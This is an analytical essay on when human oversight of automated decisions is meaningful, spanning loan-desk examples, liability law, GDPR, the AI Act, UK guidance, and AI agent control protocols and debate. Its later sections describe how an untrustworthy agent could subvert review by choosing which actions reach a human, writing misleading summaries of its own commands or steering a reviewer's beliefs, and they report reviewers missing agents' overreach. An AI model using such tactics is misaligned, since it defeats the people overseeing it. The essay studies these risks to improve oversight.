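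If the investigator changes the answer about savings to "yes", the program approves the full amount, so that answer affected the outcome. The answer about seasonal income is harder to test, because changing it to "no" brings up a question the officer never answered, about whether the employer has confirmed the job. The investigator could ask the officer now, but the officer knows how the case turned out and may want to avoid blame.

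The computation tree still provides some information. After a "no" to seasonal income, the program can only approve the full amount or refuse. It cannot approve half, so the officer's "yes" made a difference whatever they would have said next. In general, let r be the actual result and S the set of results that remain possible after the changed answer. Provided that the officer lets the program finish, there are three cases:

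- If r is not in S, the change would certainly have led to a different result.
- If r is the only member of S, the change would have made no difference.
- If S contains r and other results, the log cannot settle the matter.

If the savings had covered the slack months, the result would have been full approval. The same result is possible after a "no" to seasonal income, so the log would not show whether the first answer mattered. Such cases are probably common in long dialogues, because an early answer usually leaves many results possible. Chiodo and colleagues are therefore right that logs can't always show what a person's answer changed.

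The machine's part is much easier to reconstruct if the bank records the exact version of the program, the data it used, and any random choices it made. Without a record of those choices, a language model that picks its words partly at random would produce different questions when the investigator runs it again. The NTSB worked from a playback of the Uber car's sensor data and separately estimated what an attentive driver could have done.

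The Uber case also counts against the idea that fewer real queries make it easier to assign responsibility. By the paper's count, the case had no real queries, and investigators knew what the software and the driver had done to within a fraction of a second. The criminal case still took more than five years, and people still disagree about Uber's share of the responsibility. They disagree mainly about what the driver and the company owed to other people on the road, which a replay cannot settle.

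A dialogue can provide better evidence of fault than a single ruling. Suppose the loan program displays the question "Is there an ordinary explanation for the missing year?" and the officer types "no" without opening the file, which contains a letter explaining the parental leave. The log then records a specific mistake by a person who had the means to avoid it. If the officer only rules on a summary page, the log contains the page and the ruling, and the officer can say that the page left out the letter. Extra questions may therefore make it harder to trace what caused the harm but easier to judge whether the officer acted properly. Chiodo and colleagues have identified a real difficulty, but they have not proved that it is unavoidable.

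### Liability for increasing a risk

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow a rule from British asbestos cases when nobody can establish which part of an involved interaction caused a harm. Those cases concerned mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that even a single asbestos fibre can trigger. Many patients had worked with asbestos for several employers, and doctors could not show where each patient had breathed in the fatal fibre. Under the ordinary test of causation, every employer could blame the others, and the patient would get nothing.

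In the Fairchild case of 2002, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed mesothelioma patients to claim from any employer that had wrongly exposed them to asbestos and so materially increased their risk. In Barker v Corus, in 2006, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so an employer that accounted for 30% of a worker's exposure would pay 30% of the damages. Parliament changed this for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act later that year. A patient can now recover the full amount from one employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. If the others were bankrupt, the patient would have received only 30% under Barker.

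At the loan desk, the rule could make several parties liable for a wrongful refusal: the supplier that trained the program on biased data, the bank that gave its officers too little time, and perhaps the officer. Chiodo and colleagues hope this would discourage courts from scapegoating the officer and give companies a reason to design safer systems.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that legal scholars have criticised the asbestos rulings for resting on public policy rather than legal principle. The judges thought it unfair to leave sick workers without compensation, but their rule can make an employer pay for a disease it did not cause.

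The courts could divide liability by length of exposure because all the employers had created the same kind of risk, but there is no common scale for the biased data, confusing screen and tired officer that might contribute to harm from an AI system. Doctors also could not have identified the fatal fibre however carefully the employers kept records, whereas a bank may be unable to explain a decision because it kept no logs. A court should be slow to relax the test of causation when a company caused the uncertainty itself, unless the relaxed test works against that company.

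The rule would not have helped the Uber driver much either, because it comes from the law of compensation and she faced a criminal charge. Even in a compensation claim, the rule would have made her liable along with Uber, because looking away from the road materially increased the risk.

Htin proposes looking more closely at negligence instead. Under a formula that courts often use, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a second look at each refusal costs the bank €2 and would prevent a €5,000 loss in one case out of 1,000. Then P × L is €5, which is more than €2, so the bank is negligent if it skips the check.

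The result depends on who has to take the precaution. Htin points out that if a hospital uses an AI system because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor's burden in verifying its findings is practically infinite. The developer's burden in reducing the risk is far smaller. Htin would therefore require developers to show that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them, and require companies that use these systems to design the human's role around what people can do. Unexplained harm would count as evidence of the developer's negligence unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard.

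Htin also describes a presumption in the European Union's Product Liability Directive. If an AI system is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to explain how it caused the harm, the court presumes that it did. The developer can then try to prove otherwise, for instance with its logs. This gives companies a more direct reason than the asbestos rule does to keep the records needed for a replay.

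### Whom do people blame?

*In the loop, out of sync* tested how laypeople assign blame in two online experiments. Participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. It wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

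In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse either had to authorise the system's decisions (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). Participants gave almost the same ratings whether the nurse was in or on the loop. When the nurse was out of the loop, the ratings for all three human parties clearly differed, with the largest difference in the nurse's rating. The AI system's rating hardly changed.

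Laypeople therefore seem to ignore Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch, which the reduction scheme also leaves out. But the experiment didn't include a nurse who answers a series of questions, so it doesn't show whether people would assign blame differently in an involved interaction.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control. This changed the ratings for the IT staff and the board, but not for the nurse or the AI system. The effects were modest, explaining about 2% of the remaining variation in the ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

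People held those behind the bad design responsible, but they still did not excuse the nurse. Elish warned about this pattern. Courts and companies that want to protect operators from unfair blame cannot rely on public intuition.

### A human decision in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

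The causes of the school strike are still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026).

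Even if a human made the final decision, that person's share of the blame depends on facts that are not yet public. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several people may have worked at once, so the time each person had per target cannot be worked out from this average alone. Investigators would need to establish what the person saw, whether the warnings had reached them, and whether they had the time and authority to reject the target.

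## Which kind of oversight does the law require?

Some European and British rules on oversight apply before anyone is harmed. They use words such as "solely", "effectively" and "meaningful", and do not mention reductions or queries. A loan desk may pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

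There are three exceptions. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank might therefore lawfully decide on loans without a loan officer, as long as someone reviews the case when an applicant asks.

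In guidelines from 2017, data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely", which might suggest that any human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the guidelines require meaningful involvement, so a reviewer who approves every score without thinking does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The officer who rules on a summary page has this authority, but the officer at the first loan desk does not, because that officer can only release or stop a letter.

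In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), a notice from the French authority, reports that the finding rested on a complete absence of human intervention. The case therefore does not show how much intervention is enough. Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

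### What the court decided about SCHUFA

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

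The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), applies three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court reads this term broadly enough to include a calculated credit score.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's program computed the score automatically.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

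The CJEU concluded that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacks the information to do so.

The CJEU answered a question about how to interpret Article 22 and sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court. It did not find SCHUFA in violation of the GDPR, although Chiodo and colleagues state that the courts did. The scoring could still be lawful if German law authorised it and provided suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this, and the CJEU left the decision to it. The CJEU's press release may have contributed to the misunderstanding. Its title, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023),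 sounds like a verdict, but the text says that the law permits scoring under certain conditions.

The paper also takes the judgment to mean that a decision remains solely automated if the human does only trivial monitoring. But the CJEU applied "solely" to the production of the score, in which the banks' employees took no part. It did not rule on the employees' role, and it left open whether a bank's refusal also fell under Article 22. In the paper's terms, the court drew the boundary of the computation around SCHUFA's program, and within that boundary the human is out of the loop.

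The rule against token reviewers comes from the 2017 guidelines, so Chiodo and colleagues are wrong to suggest that any active human was thought to be enough before SCHUFA.

A procedure can also "draw strongly" on a score without being a total function, a rule under which the score fixes every outcome. Suppose a bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 60, but its officers examine all the other applications and refuse a third of them. The score doesn't fix the outcome for applicants with 60 points or more, because the officers have a real choice about them. But an applicant with 55 points is still almost certain to be refused because of the score, which is the pattern that the CJEU relied on.

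Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score may therefore be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. A computation tree cannot settle this because it shows what a bank could do with a score, not what it usually does.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Annex III classifies programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

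The text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

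The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, which the reduction classes leave out. The last two concern what the overseer can change, but they do not correspond to a single class. Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring cannot be "effective". This is true for wrongful refusals but not for all risks, because a person with only a stop button can greatly reduce some others, such as reckless loans.

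As of December 2026, banks do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, as Leaseurope reports in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the loan program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amendments also clarify the scope of a grace period for some existing systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

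### The British test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank may now generally refuse loans automatically if it provides safeguards, such as a way to contest the refusal. Stricter rules apply if it uses health data or other sensitive data.

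A decision is solely automated under the new law if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). The person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
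- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The person must do this for every decision before the organisation applies it, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or merely entering data for it to process does not count. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews an automatic record of an employee's late arrivals and then decides whether to issue a warning.

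Applied to the loan desk, the draft criteria suggest these results:

| Design | Meaningful involvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The officer must sign each letter but cannot edit it | Probably not | The officer cannot alter the decision |
| Letters go out after an hour unless the officer rewrites them | Only for letters the officer reviews | Unreviewed letters have no human involvement |
| The officer rules on a summary page | Yes, if the page is adequate and the officer is trained | The officer weighs the case and decides |
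| The program refers only scores from 50 to 70 | Only for the referred cases | Nobody reviews the others |
| The officer answers questions and the program decides | Doubtful | The officer influences the decision but cannot alter it |
| The officer answers questions and then rules | Yes, with the same conditions as for a summary page | The officer has the final say |
| The officer audits decisions once a week | No | The review comes too late |

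The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was apparently not final in November 2026, when *AdTech 3.0* listed it as forthcoming (ICO, 2026). A statutory code on the same subject is also in preparation, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

### Is involved interaction the safest choice?

Chiodo and colleagues hold that avoiding Article 22 currently requires at least an endpoint action. The regulators' guidance largely supports this. The manager in the ICO's example receives a machine's output and makes the decision, as in an endpoint action. Someone who can only stop a decision lacks the authority to alter it. Even with the right design, the person must be competent and actually consider the case.

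They also want regulators to recommend involved interaction as the ideal. They argue that someone who sees only a finished score cannot tell whether the program has infringed the applicant's rights, but the program's questions can reveal what it takes into account.

This recommendation fits the British draft less well. In an involved interaction, the program can keep computing after the officer's last answer, so the officer may have no authority over the result. A clerk who enters twelve months of income from payslips answers twelve real queries, but the ICO would treat this as data entry. An officer who judges whether an income is seasonal contributes more, but still may not be able to reverse the program's refusal.

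A bank that followed the paper's advice and replaced its summary page with a dialogue could therefore lose meaningful human involvement. It can avoid this by letting the officer make the final decision after the dialogue. The paper's definition allows this but does not require it.

The paper suggests that SCHUFA could have avoided a violation by having its program ask the banks questions. The banks' answers would have made people part of the scoring process, but if the score still determined nearly every refusal, a court might treat those answers as more data for an automated decision. A more direct solution would have been for the banks to rely less on the score.

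### Must an overseer stand outside the process?

Baum and Laux read Article 22 as requiring a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect, and Article 14 as requiring a prepared overseer who can correct a process that would otherwise run by itself. On this reading, a person who must approve every decision is not automatically an overseer, and a good corrective overseer may protect people better than a careless approver.

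Spot checks fail under the regulators' reading of Article 22 because a letter that goes out without review has no human involvement. A gate is not enough either, because an officer may have to sign every letter without being able to change any of them. Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory gate can satisfy the wording of Article 22, but the 2017 guidelines had already ruled this out in practice.

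Article 22 also gives humans a corrective role. If a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, its automatic refusal takes effect by default, and a person intervenes only if the applicant asks.

An approver who clicks without reading clearly lacks several of the abilities listed in Article 14. But the list does not require overseers to be separate from the decision process. It mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. With these systems, the person most likely to rely too much on the output is the one who makes the decision. A loan officer who decides every application could therefore also be the overseer that Article 14 requires.

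Baum and Laux can accept this, because they allow one person to have both roles. On their account, a mandatory approver can count as an overseer if they are also prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene. To reduce the conflict that having both roles creates, Baum and Laux propose adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or showing officers when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

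Article 14 also contains a gate. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, its fifth paragraph generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act puts both these two people and the overseer under the heading "human oversight", so it uses the term more broadly than Baum and Laux, who could reply that the two people belong to the decision process and that the Act requires them in addition to an overseer. They say that they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms.

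### Could a regulator use the reduction classes?

Chiodo and colleagues propose that data protection authorities include the three classes in their guidance, along with the legal obligations that apply to each. This could give developers a more concrete standard than "meaningful". The lowest class would be particularly useful because a regulator could state that a person who can only release or stop a finished decision is not meaningfully involved in it. A developer could often check whether a person's role is limited in this way from a description of the workflow.

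Promising that a design in a higher class complies would be riskier. A bank that receives a credit score and is free to ignore it has an endpoint action, even if it rarely ignores the score. Requiring involved interaction would cause a different problem, because a program that outputs only "approve" or "refuse" can't meet the strict definition. Banks could get around this by printing the officer's answers on each letter.

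A bank could comply in form only. It could give an officer the power to reverse every recommendation and record the officer's name on each file, but assign the officer 200 files per eight-hour day, or 144 seconds per file, and require a written justification for each reversal. The officer would be a gate, the design would be an endpoint action, and the records would look complete.

The UK regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

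A regulator could look for compliance in form only by asking how long officers spend on each file, how often they reverse the program's decisions, and how many errors they catch in test applications. It should not set a minimum number of reversals, because officers could meet the minimum by overturning sound decisions.

Companies that follow the published standards for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with the corresponding obligations. If a standard accepted any endpoint action as effective oversight, the bank with 200 files a day could be presumed to comply.

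### Regulating the person and the machine together

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American legal scholars, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should regulate the whole human–machine system. Lawmakers often add a person to an algorithmic system, expecting the person's strengths to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. The scholars call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It is a trap because combining people and machines creates new problems, such as poor handovers between them.

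They want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. An officer who is supposed to correct errors needs the full file, enough time and the power to reverse a refusal. If the purpose is to treat applicants with dignity, the officer needs to listen to them and explain the decision, which may be worthwhile even if the outcome rarely changes. A requirement for "a human in the loop" does not distinguish between these jobs.

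Article 14 also has a weakness under this argument. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, although automation bias also depends on design and context. The loan program's supplier can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but only the bank can give its officer more than 144 seconds per file. A rule for the whole system would also have to cover the bank's staffing and incentives.

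Such a rule would be more expensive to enforce. An inspector can check in minutes whether every file has a signature, but has to study the workplace to find out whether the officer can do the job. Regulators could start with large lenders, where one bad procedure affects many applicants, and require them to test the officers and the program together before using the system and after any major change.

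## What does the classification show about AI agents and control protocols?

A loan program makes one decision per application, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions in a day. Suppose the bank has an agent maintain its loan software. The agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and moves data, and a bank engineer reviews some of its actions. If the bank is not sure it can trust the agent, it needs an *AI control protocol*, a set of rules under which other models and people check the agent's actions.

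Chiodo and colleagues' classes extend naturally to control protocols, because a control protocol also determines where a person's answers enter a computation and what those answers can change. This is an inference from the paper, which does not analyse control protocols and mentions only that people may struggle to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

### Five questions for an evaluator

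1. **Which actions reach a person?** If 1,900 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions run without review, the engineer has no say over them. The evaluator also needs to know who sorts the actions. An untrustworthy agent that chooses which ones to refer controls its own oversight.
2. **Who writes the summary that the person sees?** As with the loan officer's summary page, cases that look the same on the screen get the same answer. If the agent describes its own commands, it can make a harmful one look harmless.
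3. **What happens after "no"?** The task may end, the agent may switch to a fallback, or it may make another proposal. An engineer who has rejected four versions of a change may approve the fifth out of weariness, so the evaluator should also ask how many proposals the protocol allows.
4. **Is the answer binding?** Something outside the agent has to enforce a refusal, including for any work that the agent has passed to other programs.
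5. **How many real queries fit into the reviewer's time?** A protocol can give the engineer power over every action and still leave no time to use it.

If the engineer needs 30 seconds to review each action, 2,000 actions take 16.7 hours. In eight hours without a break, the engineer can review at most 960 actions, or 48% of the total. Reviewing all 2,000 in that time would leave only 14.4 seconds for each. The bank can hire more reviewers, refer fewer actions or accept hastier reviews, but sending more actions to the same engineer won't make the reviews more careful.

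### When the machine may not ask in good faith

Chiodo and colleagues assume that the developer writes the machine T and includes questions because T needs the answers. They consider dishonest developers, who might ignore or invert a person's answers, but even then T does what its developer wrote. This is why they can claim that each question reveals something about the computation.

With an AI agent, the questions come from the trained model under review, and the developer knows that model's behaviour only from tests. A question may leave out the detail that matters, or concern a harmless step while a harmful one needs no approval. Twenty such questions would take ten minutes of the engineer's time and might give a false picture of the agent's work.

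The oracle model can represent this if we treat the agent as a second oracle. The developer then writes only the protocol T, without knowing in advance the engineer's answers f or the agent's behaviour a. The computation tree branches wherever the engineer or the agent could act differently, and the evaluator must determine what the engineer can prevent whatever the agent does.

Let B be the set of outcomes that the bank cannot accept, such as customer records leaving its systems. Let S(v) be everything that could still happen after the engineer's answer has led to point v. The answer has prevented the unacceptable outcomes if

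S(v) ∩ B = ∅,

which means that no outcome in B is still possible.

A real query need not offer any answer that puts B out of reach. Suppose the agent asks an engineer ten questions about how to reorganise a database. Each answer rules out some layouts, so all ten queries are real. But if the agent can still send the customer records elsewhere whatever the engineer answers, B remains within reach. Another engineer has only a stop button, which the bank's systems enforce. By the paper's count, this engineer has no real queries, but pressing the button leaves S(v) empty. Trivial monitoring can therefore prevent a disaster that a more involved interaction allows.

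The stop button helps only if the engineer has a reason to press it in time, and it cannot undo what the agent has already done. Stopping can also do damage, for instance by leaving a database half converted. This is why Carey and Everitt require that shutting a system down do no harm on average. The button also does not help the engineer improve mediocre code, though the ten questions might be very useful for that.

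### How often do users approve?

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, provide the best current evidence on approval prompts. Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

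Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks, one of the approval prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

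In this experiment, the human testers added almost nothing to Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second AI model. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own product. It found a difference in the same direction in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

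Many users had already stopped answering individual prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan covers many later actions, so rejecting it changes more and may seem worth the effort. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger.

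Experience also changes how people oversee an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved from a gate to a switch.

### Where do the approvals go?

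OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a setting in which a second AI agent reviews these requests in place of the user. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| | Manual approval | Auto-review |
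|---|---|---|
| Actions inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Actions that the second agent reviews | 0 | 720 |
| Actions that stop and wait for the user | 720 | 3 |

The second agent approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

At these rates, 144 of the bank agent's 2,000 daily actions would leave the sandbox. The engineer could review them all in 72 minutes. With auto-review, the engineer would see about three requests in a five-day week.

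OpenAI's documentation describes auto-review as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. But the reviewing agent counts as part of the machine, so auto-review eliminates 717 of the 720 queries to the human and greatly reduces the person's role. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

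Anthropic released a similar feature, "auto mode", as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Claude can read files and edit the user's project without review, while a second model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

In Anthropic's design, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but no summary or explanation from the agent, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Without them, however, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

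When the reviewer denies a proposal, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, so a denial usually leads to a new proposal. The user steps in after three denials in a row or 20 in one session, limits that Claude doesn't set.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work, for example, has not necessarily agreed to an irreversible deletion. The user knows best what they agreed to, so a developer who can prompt the user only a few times could do so when consent is in doubt.

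Some designs leave people out of the checking almost entirely. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published "loops", reusable specifications that let an agent pursue a goal and check its own results. In 35 of them, the main check is an automatic test or rule, and in 11 another model judges the work. Only one relies mainly on a person. The collection shows how people design loops, not how often they use them. A person still writes the goal and the stopping rule before the work starts, like an officer who sets lending rules in advance.

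### How can a few judgements check a long computation?

Research on AI debate also starts from the shortage of human time, and it modelled human judgement as an oracle before Chiodo and colleagues did. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long contract that an AI has drafted. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every contract in full would be far too expensive.

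Their model has two debaters, A and B, and a verifier that can consult a person. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. A carries out the task and writes down every step.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking the person if it depends on human judgement.

If A's conclusion is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B can point to it. B's objection fails if every step is right. The number of human judgements is O(1), so it stays below a fixed limit however long the task is. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and the verifier needs far less.

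This version uses *cross-examination*, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating, which makes lies harder to keep consistent. In another version, without cross-examination, A states the state of the computation at its halfway point, B chooses the half it disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

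People sometimes disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle give random answers. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw. A predicts that three-quarters of people would see the flaw. If B objects, the verifier asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who see it is close enough to three-quarters.

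The number of judgements is now O(K²), where K measures how sensitive the result is to people's answers. If K is 5, a shift of one percentage point in how people answer each question changes the probability of the final result by at most five points. The number of judgements still does not depend directly on the length of the task, but K may grow with it. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the method saves nothing.

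A fixed number can also be very large. With the constants printed in the paper, the verifier needs 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples when K is 1, or about 20 million. An engineer who made 960 judgements a day would need more than 20,000 days. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so this figure is not a requirement of debate in general. But the theorem is about how the work grows, and the total can still be too much for one person.

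The results also rest on strong assumptions. One debater must argue honestly, both must be able to predict human judgement very accurately, and a person with enough time must be able to verify the full reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the questions.

A dishonest debater may also quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one impossibly long to refute. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets an honest debater win using about as much computation as a dishonest one, under certain stability assumptions.

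*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. Inspecting log₂(s) + 3 bits is enough for a problem that a circuit with s components can solve, which is about 23 bits for a million components. But a bit of a transcript is not the same as a human judgement, and some bits may take a person much longer to assess than others.

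### What the papers from autumn 2026 add

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September, shows that a debater can lead a judge to the correct verdict while also influencing what else the judge believes. In its example, a debater asked only to prove that a bridge is unsafe can choose accurate evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. Small choices like this can add up over many rounds without affecting the verdict. Checking several rounds together can limit this, but it gives the verifier more work.

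The bank's engineer could be in a similar position. Even if the agent's descriptions are all accurate, it may influence what the engineer believes about the software by choosing which facts to mention. An evaluator who only counts wrong approvals would miss this influence.

In October, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether someone can check an AI's conclusion without seeing the confidential data behind it. For example, an employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgement of medical records that the employer should not see. They proved that no method, including debate, can protect the data in every such case.

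The problem can be solved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, if the physician digitally signs each answer. The employer can then verify that the answers are genuine without seeing them, and no longer needs an honest opponent to find mistakes. But a signature shows only that the physician gave the answer, not that it was right. The method also saves the physician no work, because the AI needs a signed answer to every question in the assessment.

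*The Ineliminable Anchor*, also from October, bases its case for outside judgement on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The paper claims that a similar limit applies to AI models and the programs that monitor them. Gödel's theorems are about formal proofs, so the comparison with a program that reviews commands is loose. Even if the comparison holds, it does not show how much human input is enough.

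### Fewer questions or more?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) restates debate researchers' aim of asking people few questions. Chiodo and colleagues instead recommend the designs with the most real queries. These recommendations concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Debate is a method for checking a claim. It assumes that human judgement applied to every step would settle whether the claim is true, and it is meant to reach the same verdict with less human judgement. Chiodo and colleagues are also concerned with cases where the result is still open and the person's values should shape it. For example, a route planner cannot determine from one disputed step whether a driver would rather take the train.

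Debate also uses human judgment at a stage that the reduction classes don't cover. In the 2023 model, people judge disputed steps while the debaters are in training. Once the system is in use, it runs without human judges, and users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw. Chiodo and colleagues exclude training from their classes, so they would classify the finished system as human-out-of-the-loop.

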